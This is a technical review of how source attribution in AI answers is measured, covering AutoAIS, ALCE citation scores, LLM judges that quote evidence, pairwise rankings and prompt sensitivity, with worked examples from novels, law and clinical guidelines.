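The AutoAIS score is the percentage of questions with a positive verdict. The formula does not take a maximum over the paragraphs a system found, so the system gets no credit for a good one it did not return. An answer giving the total length of the film trilogy would pass only if one paragraph listed all three running times or the total.

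The full answer gets one verdict, even if it is a list. For example, one system answered a question about the order of Netflix's Marvel shows with six titles, and a single wrong title would make the whole answer unattributable. The original AIS standard works the same way.

### Citation recall and precision

Many systems cite several passages for one sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for these systems. (The first author is Tianyu Gao; Luyu Gao led the work on RARR.) ALCE joins the cited passages and then runs the TRUE classifier on the combined text. Each passage is 100 words long, and a statement, usually one sentence, can cite at most three.

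Let φ(*p*, *s*) be 1 if the classifier finds that text *p* entails statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. For a statement *s* that cites a set of passages *C*:

- *Citation recall* is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(*C* joined, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is *irrelevant* if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(the rest of *C* joined, *s*) = 1. In other words, *c* does not support the statement alone, and the other passages support it without *c*.
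- *Citation precision* is 1 for a citation if the statement's recall is 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

A response's citation recall is the average over its statements, and its citation precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose the sentence about *The Fellowship of the Ring* cites snippets 1 and 2, and the sentence about the trilogy cites all three. The cited snippets support both sentences, so recall is 100 per cent. In the first sentence, snippet 2 is irrelevant because snippet 1 is enough. In the second, removing any snippet leaves the total unsupported, so all three are relevant. Four of the five citations count as precise, so precision is 80 per cent.

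If the second sentence had not cited snippet 3, its recall would be 0. Its two remaining citations would also get a precision of 0, although both contain numbers needed for the total. Precision therefore partly repeats what recall measures.

ALCE does not require the smallest possible set of citations. If two passages each support a statement on their own, both count as precise. Gao, Yen and colleagues allowed this because people often cite more than one source for an important claim, such as medical advice.

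The rule is less fair to passages that support only part of a statement. For example, a sentence might give the lengths of the first two films and cite snippet 1 and a table that lists both lengths. Snippet 1 supports half of the sentence, but the table alone is enough, so ALCE marks snippet 1 as irrelevant. Human annotators in the same study could give credit for partial support, and they rated about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant as relevant. The classifier can't recognise partial support because it has only two outputs. Gao, Yen and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support in 2023, but got poor results.

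How the passages are cut also affects a joined score. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) built a system that first picks out short excerpts from the source documents and then writes each sentence from a few of them. The excerpts serve as citations, but they are often sentence fragments. When the classifier received the full sentences around the excerpts instead, the AutoAIS score of one version of the system on news summaries rose from 48.9 to 83.9 per cent. For another version it rose only from 72.8 to 75.0. Some of this rise could reflect extra support, because full sentences contain more information. The rest may occur because the classifier was trained mostly on whole sentences and works poorly on fragments.

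### Answers, sentences or single facts

The size of the claim matters as much as how the source is treated. Gao and colleagues quote a short text by PaLM, a Google language model, about the television series *Millie Inbetween*. The first sentence describes it as a British comedy series, the second gives its premiere as 24 February 2014 on BBC One, and the third names two producers. Suppose the source confirmed everything except the channel.

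| Unit | Units supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Sentence | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Single fact | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The five facts here are the kind of series, the date, the channel and the two producers. All three scores are for the same text with the same error.

A score for the whole answer is best for finding answers that a reader can rely on completely, but it gives an answer with one wrong detail the same score as a complete fabrication. Scoring smaller units, often called atomic facts, shows where the error is, but it is hard to decide what counts as one fact. "A British comedy series" could be one fact or two, and splitting it would change the score to 5 out of 6. Gao and colleagues chose sentences because linguists have no agreed definition of a claim, and because other researchers can easily reproduce a split into sentences.

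The facts also have to be written out, usually by a language model. In ALCE's separate test of whether answers are correct, InstructGPT breaks a human-written reference answer into three short claims, and the TRUE classifier then checks whether the system's answer, used as the premise, entails each one. Gao, Yen and colleagues inspected 120 of these claims and found 8 that were irrelevant to the question or unfaithful to the reference answer. The classifier's mistakes were a bigger problem, as its verdicts matched their own on 80 per cent of 120 pairs.

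One drawback of scoring sentences is that some don't need a source. Gao and colleagues note that their score penalises a remark such as "I agree." Honovich and colleagues found a similar problem in dialogue, where one reply began "I've never heard of stamps" and then defined philately correctly. The leading methods marked the reply as inconsistent, although the human label excluded personal remarks. A program that split the reply into facts could drop the remark and check only the definition.

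### Probabilities or verdicts, and a newer classifier

The RARR formula averages probabilities, while Bohnet and colleagues averaged pass-or-fail verdicts. If three sentences have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average probability is 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, all three pass, so averaging the verdicts gives 100 per cent. Probabilities keep more information, which would help if they reliably indicated how well the source supports each sentence.

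Slobodkin and colleagues tested this against human ratings of the sentences in their study. They also tested whether a newer classifier, TrueTeacher, should replace the one from TRUE, as its earlier results suggested it should. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used models of five sizes to summarise news articles, and a 540-billion-parameter model to label each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. This gave them 1.4 million training examples containing errors that real models make. Adding these examples to the training data of an 11-billion-parameter T5 raised its average on TRUE's five summary datasets from 82.7 to 87.8, compared with 84.9 for the model that supplied the labels.

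Slobodkin and colleagues used rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items. The table shows Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Classifier | Average of verdicts | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 0.466 | 0.348 |
| TrueTeacher | 0.455 | 0.341 |

The older classifier came out slightly ahead, so they kept it. A second measure of rank correlation, Spearman's, gave the same order.

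The lead is too small to settle which classifier is better. Slobodkin and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 150 items and reported 95 per cent intervals of 0.46 to 0.47 for TRUE and 0.45 to 0.46 for TrueTeacher. These narrow intervals probably describe the average over the 1,000 samples, because a correlation based on 150 items would normally vary by about 0.05 from one sample to the next. It is safer to conclude that TrueTeacher's large gain on summaries did not carry over to this task. This may be because TrueTeacher learned from full articles and summaries, whereas many items here paired a single sentence with short excerpts. Its gain was also measured against a classifier trained on Adversarial NLI, not against the six-dataset version that AutoAIS uses.

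The gap between verdicts and probabilities is about ten times as large and appears for both classifiers, so it is more convincing. Part of it may come from how rank correlation works. If every sentence in two answers is attributable, both answers get a perfect score from human raters and from correct verdicts. Their average probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.94, which ranks them in a meaningless order. Still, verdicts are probably the better choice for ranking answers as people do.

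### Classifiers in use in 2025 and 2026

Papers such as *LAQuer* still used the TRUE classifier in 2025, partly because anyone can run it. Google released the six-dataset version publicly as *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*, under an open licence. Using the same model also makes new scores easier to compare with old ones, provided that the unit and the treatment of passages are the same.

Other trained models can now be used instead, including Bespoke-7B, which was built to check claims against documents, and the entailment-trained scorers that Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein tested in 2026.

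## Asking a language model for yes or no and quoted evidence

A general language model can attempt the same task as an entailment classifier using only written instructions. In 2024 Bohnet and colleagues wrote such instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read up to a million tokens at once. That was enough for a whole novel, so they did not have to select passages or combine scores.

### The prompt

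The prompt contains the full text of the book, then the instructions, the question and the answer. The model has to judge whether the book supports the answer and extract "literal passages from the context as evidence". It returns both as JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. The field `answer_is_entailed_by_context` is "yes" or "no", and `evidence` is a list of passages.

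The output below is a reconstruction of one of Bohnet and colleagues' test cases, on the script of the film *Phone Booth*. The question was what "the Caller" shot at while a man named Stu was in the booth. The model accepted the answer, which was the yellow pages hanging there. The two passages are script lines that they print beside the verdict, but the model may have picked others.

```
{
  "answer_is_entailed_by_context": "yes",
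  "evidence": [
    "May I call attention to the yellow pages?",
    "There's a bullet hole straight through it."
  ]
}
```

The accuracy score is the percentage of answers that get a "yes", and the passages do not affect it. If the list were empty, or the lines came from a different film, this answer would still count. The model writes its verdict before the passages, because the prompt ends with the name of the yes-or-no field.

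The instructions use "supported", "correct" and "entailed" interchangeably, and once say that the text should support the answer "directly". But an answer can be correct without being supported, as with the misprinted birth year. A model that took "directly" literally might reject even the original answer about George Harrison's age, because it takes some arithmetic. The closing question, whether the answer is correct "according to the context", comes closest to the AIS standard. The prompt has no worked examples of hard cases like those Rashkin and colleagues gave their human raters.

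There is also no rule for partly supported answers. Answers in the book experiment could be up to five sentences long, and each got a single verdict. The instructions require evidence even for a "no", but if a book never mentions a subject, there is no passage to copy.

### Two novels in 2024

Bohnet and colleagues first used the prompt on *Les Misérables* (732,000 tokens) and Mayne Reid's adventure novel *The Wild Huntress* (230,000 tokens). They chose the second because it is less popular, so models were less likely to have learned its plot in training. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 1,117 questions about the first book and 1,000 about the second, with instructions to avoid naming characters and to require an understanding of the whole story. A typical question is how the relationship between the "fallen woman" (Fantine) and the "man of God" (Bishop Myriel) affects the "redeemed soul" (Jean Valjean).

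Some systems answered from memory, some from up to 4,000 tokens of passages found by keyword search, and one from the whole book. Gemini then judged every answer with the whole book in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers it accepted, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| System | Text available for answering | *Les Misérables* | *The Wild Huntress* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 87.7 ± 1.8 | 27.3 ± 2.8 |
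| Claude 3 | Retrieved passages | 85.6 ± 2.1 | 72.2 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Retrieved passages | 84.6 ± 2.1 | 72.1 ± 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole book | 92.2 ± 1.6 | 90.0 ± 1.9 |

Gemini did nearly as well on *Les Misérables* without the book as with it, so these questions barely test whether a system has read the text. Reid's *The Wild Huntress* is a much better test, and giving Gemini the whole book raised its score there by 63 points. The 18-point gap between the whole book and retrieved passages on that novel is harder to interpret, because the retrieval scores come from other companies' models and the gap could reflect the model as well as the text it was given.

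The 92.2 per cent is high for answers of this length. If every answer had five sentences, each equally and independently likely to be supported, each sentence would need a 98.4 per cent chance of being supported to reach that score. Gemini's answers may have been that good, but a rater that missed an occasional unsupported sentence would produce the same score. The vague questions probably helped too, since an answer about how a theme develops is hard to get wrong.

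The confidence intervals are also too narrow. They account for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for rater mistakes, and they assume that the questions are independent, but some overlap. Of the 20 *Les Misérables* questions that Bohnet and colleagues print, three ask how the story explores societal injustice, and two about Fantine and the bishop differ only in their last few words.

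### Comparing answers in pairs

The four scores on *Les Misérables* are within 8 points of each other, and only the whole-book score differs significantly from the rest. Bohnet and colleagues suspected that most of the answers were correct and differed mostly in whether they had the right amount of detail, which a yes-or-no verdict can't measure. They therefore relied mainly on pairwise comparison.

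The rater receives the book, a question and two answers in random order, and returns "A is better", "B is better" or "None". Accuracy comes first in the instructions, followed by relevance, detail and clarity. "None" is for pairs in which both answers contain errors, and Bohnet and colleagues left those pairs out of the analysis. They compared each pair of systems on 200 questions. Seven systems make 21 pairs, which would take 4,200 comparisons, each with the whole book in the prompt.

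They turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also common in rating chess players. Each system *i* has a strength γᵢ, and the probability that its answer beats one from system *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

If *wᵢⱼ* is the number of times that *i* beat *j*, the fitted strengths are the ones that maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* [ln γᵢ − ln(γᵢ + γⱼ)]

These strengths make the observed results most probable. On *Les Misérables*, Gemini had a strength of 3.47 with the whole book and 0.82 with retrieved passages, so the whole-book answer should win 3.47 / (3.47 + 0.82), or 81 per cent, of comparisons. Against GPT-4 Turbo with retrieved passages, the figure was 74 per cent.

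This separates the systems much better than scores of 92 and 85 do. But the strengths are only relative. With the "None" results removed, a system could rank first even if most of its answers contained errors.

The printed examples also raise doubts about the individual judgements. Three of them include the same Gemini answer, in which Marian Holt, the huntress of Reid's title, takes up hunting after her lover tricks her into a sham marriage. Twice the rater described both answers in the pair as accurate. The third time it returned "None", partly because the novel suggests that Marian could hunt long before the betrayal. That objection applies equally to the other two comparisons.

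In another example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that Bishop Myriel and Fantine never meet, which is true. The rater counted this as an error and wrote that they meet when Valjean saves Fantine from arrest. The bishop isn't in that scene, and the rater had apparently confused him with Valjean. It chose the other answer partly because of this supposed error.

Later studies of pairwise judging have had mixed results. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five models on 403 pairs of responses. Only one response in each pair used what was known about the user appropriately. When the models scored each response separately out of five, the better one scored higher in 63 per cent of pairs and tied in 36 per cent. When they saw both responses together, they chose the better one 89 per cent of the time.

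Forcing a model to choose between two answers is less helpful when they are similar in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave pairs of answers almost the same scores out of ten but still picked winners, and often picked differently when asked again. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding features that appeal to a judge but are unrelated to quality reversed about 35 per cent of pairwise preferences, compared with 9 per cent of absolute scores.

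Pairwise comparison is therefore a reasonable way to rank systems that really differ. It can't replace the yes-or-no check for someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is supported, because the better of two answers may still be unsupported.

### The NarrativeQA check

The novels had no independent reference answers, so Bohnet and colleagues also tested their rater on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about books and film scripts. Annotators had written the questions, and two reference answers for each, from Wikipedia summaries of the stories. Bohnet and colleagues sampled 500 questions, and Gemini answered each in one sentence from the full text.

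Gemini then judged these answers against the full text, with nearly the same prompt as for the novels. Separately, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini judged them against the reference answers, without the text. An answer passed if it was very similar to either reference answer, apart from the wording. The raters accepted close to 65 per cent of Gemini's answers this way, and Gemini accepted noticeably more when it judged them against the full text.

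To find out why, Bohnet and colleagues examined ten random cases in which the reference-answer raters output no and the full-text rater output yes. They concluded that the reference answers were wholly or partly wrong in nine. The raters that used them were still working correctly, since a judge of this kind should follow the reference answer in its prompt (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026).

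Some of the nine are clear errors in the dataset. One question is how a bank robber called Grommet dies in *Point Break*. In the 1991 script he is shot, but in the reference answers he falls to his death, because those answers come from a summary of the 2015 remake.

Other cases are less clear. Gemini gave the age of Anne's youngest daughter in *Rilla of Ingleside* as 19, while the reference answers were about 15. She is nearly 15 when the book opens and 19 towards the end. In *Dog Day Afternoon*, a detective and Sonny's mother both try to get him to surrender, and according to the paper's note, both answers are correct. For *The Sorrows of Satan*, Gemini answered that Tempest faints when he learns that his friend is Lucifer, but the supporting passage describes him only as "frozen and mute". These cases are better evidence that many of the questions have several acceptable answers than that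 the reference answers were wrong.

In the tenth case, the full-text rater made the mistake. The question was about what Peter Pan believed a pram was. He comes across one in Kensington Gardens and thinks it must be alive. Gemini answered that he believed it was "something to sit in", which describes what a pram is, and then accepted its own answer.

The same model wrote and judged all of these answers. If it misreads a passage when answering, it may well misread it again when checking, and the error counts as a success. Ten cases are too few to show how often this happens. The 95 per cent confidence interval for nine out of ten runs from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent. The sample also excludes any wrong answer that both kinds of rater accepted. A full-text rater from another company would have been a better test, but Bohnet and colleagues could not use one because Gemini 1.5 Pro was then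 the only publicly available frontier model that could read a whole novel.

A model might also score its own writing too highly. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, found that models scored their own responses about 3 per cent higher on average than those of other models. A bias of that size would explain little of the 18-point gap on *The Wild Huntress*. Repeated misreadings are a more serious concern, and could occur without this bias.

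Bohnet and colleagues also repeated the pairwise comparison on NarrativeQA. Gemini, given the full text, and GPT-4 Turbo, given the reference answers, ranked the systems in broadly the same order. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus with retrieved passages, which Gemini ranked higher, apparently because its answers were more detailed. For example, when asked how a character called Gus was killed, all three models with retrieved passages mentioned an ice pick in the neck, but only Claude added that he was in an elevator. The instructions for this test listed accuracy as the only criterion and had an "Equal" option for two correct answers, so a rater that followed them would not have rewarded the extra detail.

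### Which agreement figures apply to yes or no

Bohnet and colleagues report several agreement figures, and most of them are for pairwise choices. Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement.

| Comparison | Kind of verdict | Text available to the rater | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with GPT-4 Turbo | Pairwise | None | 71.2% | 0.302 |
| Gemini with GPT-4 Turbo | Pairwise | Retrieved passages | 75.4% | 0.497 |
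| The same, with the answers in reverse order | Pairwise | Retrieved passages | 76.2% | 0.477 |
| Gemini with itself | Pairwise | Whole book | 86% | 0.598 |
| Reference-answer raters with a manual check | Yes or no | Reference answers | 95% | – |

The 95 per cent figure comes from 300 NarrativeQA examples that Bohnet and colleagues inspected by hand. It shows that a model can reliably tell whether a short answer matches a reference answer, which is much easier than checking an answer against a novel. None of the figures measures how often the whole-book rater's yes or no matches the judgement of a person who knows the book.

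The pairwise figures were part of a test of whether models prefer their own answers, in which Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo each judged both models' answers. Agreement rates can't show whether they do, because two models could agree on 75 per cent of pairs and each prefer its own answer in all the rest.

### How much the prompt matters

The Gemini 1.5 Pro results are now mainly of historical interest, but language models are still used to judge whether a source supports a response, and later studies have tested the prompts more carefully. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts on each of three models, using human labels for about 400 responses to requests about a document. A response counted as supported if the document backed every claim that needed backing. The documents in their benchmark average 2,500 tokens and have at most 32,000.

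The table shows six of the prompts. Each cell gives the true positive rate and then the true negative rate, in per cent.

| Prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 96 / 5 | 99 / 6 | 93 / 27 |
| Label every sentence, then give a verdict | 99 / 13 | 97 / 13 | 89 / 55 |
| A separate question for each part of the response | 90 / 21 | 90 / 35 | 78 / 79 |
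| JSON with a label and excerpt for each sentence | 96 / 31 | 88 / 47 | 69 / 53 |
| The same, with strict instructions | 95 / 44 | 83 / 68 | 65 / 66 |
| Strict JSON, then a second check of each excerpt | 79 / 63 | 61 / 82 | 51 / 74 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 95 per cent of the unsupported responses when it gave one verdict on each whole response. Bohnet and colleagues also had it give one verdict per answer, on sources up to 300 times as long as the average document here. Their prompt was different, as the one here asks for step-by-step reasoning and does not ask for passages. In their test, Gemini did not accept everything, and it rejected 73 per cent of the answers about *The Wild Huntress* that it had written without the book. But those answers probably contained gross errors, while many of the unsupported responses here may have had one bad claim among many good ones. The 92 per cent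 on *Les Misérables* is therefore hard to trust, because the errors in those answers would mostly be subtler.

The two JSON prompts without a second check show the effect of strictness. The stricter one told the model to treat a sentence as unsupported unless it had "straightforward, indisputable" evidence, and to use only trivial world knowledge. It also required the excerpt to entail the whole sentence. With the stricter prompt, the models rejected 13 to 21 percentage points more of the unsupported responses and accepted 1 to 6 points fewer of the supported ones.

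Newer models respond to wording just as strongly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compares the original prompt for this benchmark with a slightly modified version, on 320 responses. With the original, GPT-5 accepted 93 per cent of the supported responses and rejected 28 per cent of the unsupported ones. With the modified version, it accepted 73 per cent and rejected 68 per cent. Plain accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing a judge, because Gemini 1.5 Pro with the original prompt had the highest accuracy in the comparison, 81 per cent, but rejected only 10 of 68 unsupported responses.

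### One word or JSON

In Jacovi and colleagues' test, JSON prompts did well for two of the three models, but these prompts also split the response into sentences and required excerpts. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the format in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*. The task was to decide whether cited segments of a video or its soundtrack support a single fact. They adapted the earlier prompts into three versions. The simple version returns only "yes" or "no", the step-by-step version gives reasons first, and the JSON version has a field for describing the evidence, then one for the verdict. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on 917 test items.

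| Model | Simple | Step by step | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.9 | 70.3 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.8 | 71.7 | 73.1 |

JSON was best only for Gemini 3 Pro, and no model's score varied by more than about 3 points. Wan and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash with the simple prompt for this step because it scored only 0.2 points below the best combination and was more efficient to run. On the related task of deciding whether a sentence needs checking, JSON was best for all three Gemini models, step-by-step reasoning for GPT-5.2, and the simple prompt for Google's open model Gemma 3.

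When the claim is a single fact, the layout of the output makes little difference. This suggests that the earlier study's gains came mainly from splitting the response and from the strict wording, although the newer test used different models and video instead of text.

Wan and colleagues also directly tested splitting responses into single facts, using 80 responses that people had rated. An overall score from 1 to 5 correlated at 0.35 with the human scores, and a score built from single facts correlated at 0.86. Most of that improvement came from a part of the score that measures whether sentences have citations where they need them. The correlation rose only from 0.43 to 0.59 for whether the citations fully support the facts, which is closest to what AutoAIS measures.

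Splitting an answer into claims doesn't have to mean more calls to the model. In *VERDI* (2026), the judge records an outcome for each claim and then a final verdict, all in one call. JSON makes such output easier for a program to use, but models sometimes put other text around it. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) reports that this happened in about a fifth of 7,200 outputs, though the program still recovered a verdict from every one.

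### More precise instructions in 2026

Recent prompts have rules for cases that Bohnet and colleagues left open, but the rules differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose again that the Harrison paragraph gives two release dates for the album, and that he was 25 on one and 26 on the other.

- The yes-or-no prompt in *KEEP-Bench* (2026) counts a statement as entailed if it follows from at least one coherent part of the text, even if another part contradicts it. Both ages would get a "yes".
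- *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checks medical claims against quotations from clinical guidelines. A claim counts as contradicted if the quotation conflicts with any point in it, whatever else the quotation supports. If the quotation contained both dates, both ages would count as contradicted.
- The fact-checking prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has a separate label for conflicting evidence, which would presumably apply to both.

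The fact-checking prompt also includes rules for partial support. A claim counts as supported only if the cited passages establish all of it, and as refuted if they contradict any part. In one version, the model judges each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and a vote over the five verdicts decides the result.

Other prompts separate questions that the 2024 wording combined. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge may use the user's question to work out what a claim is about, but never as evidence for it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) has separate fields for whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. In its example, a claim that describes a Taylor series as a finite sum cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the citation passes on relevance and fails on support. Six models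 labelled the test data, and 263 of their 378 split decisions were about relevance, so support was easier to agree on.

Prompts also differ in which evidence they ask for. Bohnet and colleagues asked for passages that support the model's own judgement, so a model that answers "yes" isn't asked for passages that point to "no". *Attribution Gradients* (2025), which describes a tool for examining AI answers that cite research papers, instead has GPT-5.1 extract every passage that counts for or against a claim.

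## What the extracted passages can and cannot show

Extracted evidence gives people something specific to check. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, found that readers verified answers faster and more accurately when they could see the supporting sentences. But a rater can copy passages that have little to do with its verdict. In the tests by Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro cited two passages from *Les Misérables* to support its mistake about Fantine and Bishop Myriel meeting. Neither passage describes such a meeting. In one, Valjean rarely enters the women's workroom at his factory, and in the other he wanders through the fields after leaving a town.

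### Four tests of a quotation

Good evidence needs four properties, and each has its own test.

- *Genuine*: the passage is in the source. A program can test this by searching the source for the quoted words.
- *Sufficient*: the passage supports the whole answer without the rest of the source. The test is a second entailment check that receives only the question, the answer and the quotation.
- *Fairly chosen*: the rater has not left out a passage that points the other way. To test this, a person or another model has to search the rest of the source.
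- *Influential*: the passage affected the verdict. The test is to delete it from the source and run the rater again.

A quotation can pass some of these tests and still mislead. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of questions about Canadian federal law. In one question, an embassy in Ottawa has bought a home for visiting diplomats, and a citizens' group objects under an Act that restricts purchases by non-Canadians. Suppose a system answers that the purchase is illegal, and a rater accepts this and quotes subsection 4(1), which bars non-Canadians from buying "any residential property", directly or indirectly.

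The quotation is genuine. It is probably sufficient, since most readers would count a foreign state as non-Canadian, though a strict rater might also want the Act's definition of the term. But it is not fairly chosen, because subsection 4(4) lets a foreign state buy residential property for diplomatic purposes despite the ban. The purchase is therefore legal, and the verdict is wrong.

To test whether subsection 4(1) influenced the rater's verdict, an experimenter could delete the subsection and run the rater again. If the rater then rejected the answer, the subsection probably affected the first verdict. If the rater still accepted the answer, it might have relied on the Act's title, which also mentions the prohibition, or on news reports about the ban from its training data.

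### Matching the words

String matching takes little compute and needs no language model, but someone has to decide how far a quotation may differ from the source. *Verifiable by Construction* had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Its matching program ignores differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation. It also accepts an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation if the fragments around it appear in the source in the same order.

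All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed this check. Of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, 69 per cent passed and 45 per cent matched the source exactly.

Because the program allows ellipses, a quotation can pass even if it reverses the source's meaning. For example, a model could shorten "Harrison was not the first Beatle to quit the band" to "Harrison was … the first Beatle to quit the band". This would pass because both fragments are in the source, in the right order, and long enough for the program to count. Few of the models used ellipses often, so this probably had little effect on the results.

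Xu and colleagues went further and accepted quotations made of joined fragments if each fragment was in the statute, because the model that wrote their answers often joined the opening words of a provision to the subparagraph that applied. This is a normal way to quote a statute. But a model could also join the opening words to the wrong subparagraph, and every fragment would still match.

*VERDI* computes a score instead of accepting or rejecting each quotation. It counts a quotation as found if at least 80 per cent of its words match the source, and the score is the share of quoted text found, weighted by length. If a rater quotes a 30-word passage that is in the source and a 10-word passage that is not, the score is 0.75. This method tolerates small copying errors, but it would also tolerate a wrong date. "Wonderwall Music, his first solo album, came out in November 1971" would pass if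 the source had the same sentence with "1968", because ten of the eleven words match.

VERDI combines the quotation score with other features of the rater's written reasoning to predict whether the verdict is right. With GPT-4.1 mini as the rater, the combination had an area under the ROC curve of 0.72 on news summaries, 0.74 on claims about Wikipedia and 0.91 on scientific claims. On the first two datasets, other features predicted better than the quotation score. The best single predictor for the summaries was how consistently the reasoning steps agreed with the verdict (0.68), and for the Wikipedia claims it was the number of words such as "not" and "never" (0.72).

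Matching is most useful for catching invented quotations. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on their legal dataset and tested it on 195 questions, with and without the text of the relevant Act. With the text, the model produced 344 quotations, and their program could trace 80 per cent of them to the Act. Without it, the model still produced 273 quotations, but the program could trace only 17 per cent of them.

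### Whether the quotation is enough

Genuine quotations often cover only part of an answer. In one answer from *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Opus 5 recommended telling a patient about low-dose aspirin (81 mg a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy) to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The passage it quoted includes the drug, dose and purpose, but not the week to start.

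To test sufficiency, the study gave DeepSeek V4 Flash only the question, the claim and the quotation. On 70 cases, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). The table gives results for six of the 14 models, as percentages of all the claims each model generated.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after a further search |
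|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Five of these models attached a genuine quotation to nearly every claim, but their scores for full support ranged from 33 to 78 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 37 per cent, and 43 per cent in each of two repeat runs. Its quotations partly supported almost all of the remaining claims. Usually these claims added a detail that was not in the quotation, as in the aspirin example. Less often, they made a recommendation stronger than it was in the guideline or applied it to more patients.

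Sentence length explains some of the difference between models, because a longer sentence has more details to support. Claude Opus 5 wrote many more sentences of at least 35 words than GPT-5.4 did. But even among claims under 25 words with a genuine quotation, the quotation was sufficient for 59 per cent of Claude Opus 5's claims and 81 per cent of GPT-5.4's.

Most of the support missing from the quotations was in the guidelines. When a claim added a detail that its quotation didn't support, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the sections that the answering model had read. It found full support for another 316 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims, which raised the share of fully supported claims from 37 to 85 per cent. The same model searched for the support and judged it, so the 85 per cent may be somewhat too high. Even so, an insufficient quotation is weak evidence that the source doesn't support the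 answer.

A system that rejects every answer with an insufficient quotation will lose many good answers. This happened with all three models that Jacovi and colleagues tested when they used their strictest prompt, which added a second check of each excerpt.

Models also often miss evidence when finding it is their only task. Radevski and colleagues tested models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one place. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model found only 38 per cent of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, although 88 per cent of the sentences it selected were marked. A 1-billion-parameter model trained for this task found 69 per cent of the marked sentences, and 90 per cent of its selections were marked. A reader shown the larger model's evidence would usually see relevant sentences, but often not enough of them to verify the answer.

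### Verdict first or evidence first

Bohnet and colleagues' prompt makes the model write its verdict before the passages. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the prompt and the tokens already written. Let *x* be the prompt, including the source, *v* the verdict and *e* the passages that the model writes out. With the verdict first, the probability of the whole output is

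P(*v*, *e* | *x*) = P(*v* | *x*) × P(*e* | *x*, *v*)

With the evidence first, it is

P(*e*, *v* | *x*) = P(*e* | *x*) × P(*v* | *x*, *e*)

In the first formula, the probability of the verdict doesn't include *e*. A program could stop the model straight after "yes" or "no" and get the same verdict, so the written passages can only justify it afterwards. The same lines in the source may still have influenced the verdict, because the whole source is in the prompt. Many current models also write out reasoning before their visible reply. If they consider the passages there, the order of the visible fields matters less.

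The argument for extracting evidence first is that the model can then use it to reach a verdict. Suppose it has to check the total length of the *Lord of the Rings* films. If it first copies out the three running times, it can add them side by side instead of finding them scattered through the source. If it searches for a passage and finds none, that should also make a "no" more likely.

But the model can still reach a verdict without using the passages it listed. It may also lean towards one verdict from the start and select passages that fit, in which case the passages don't determine the verdict even though they appear before it.

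*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether models act on the evidence they list. (This is Haoran Xu, not Jiakang Xu, who led the work on Canadian law.) The test used 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators had labelled the evidence for all 150 as conflicting or cherry-picked. The models received this evidence and could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information".

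One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

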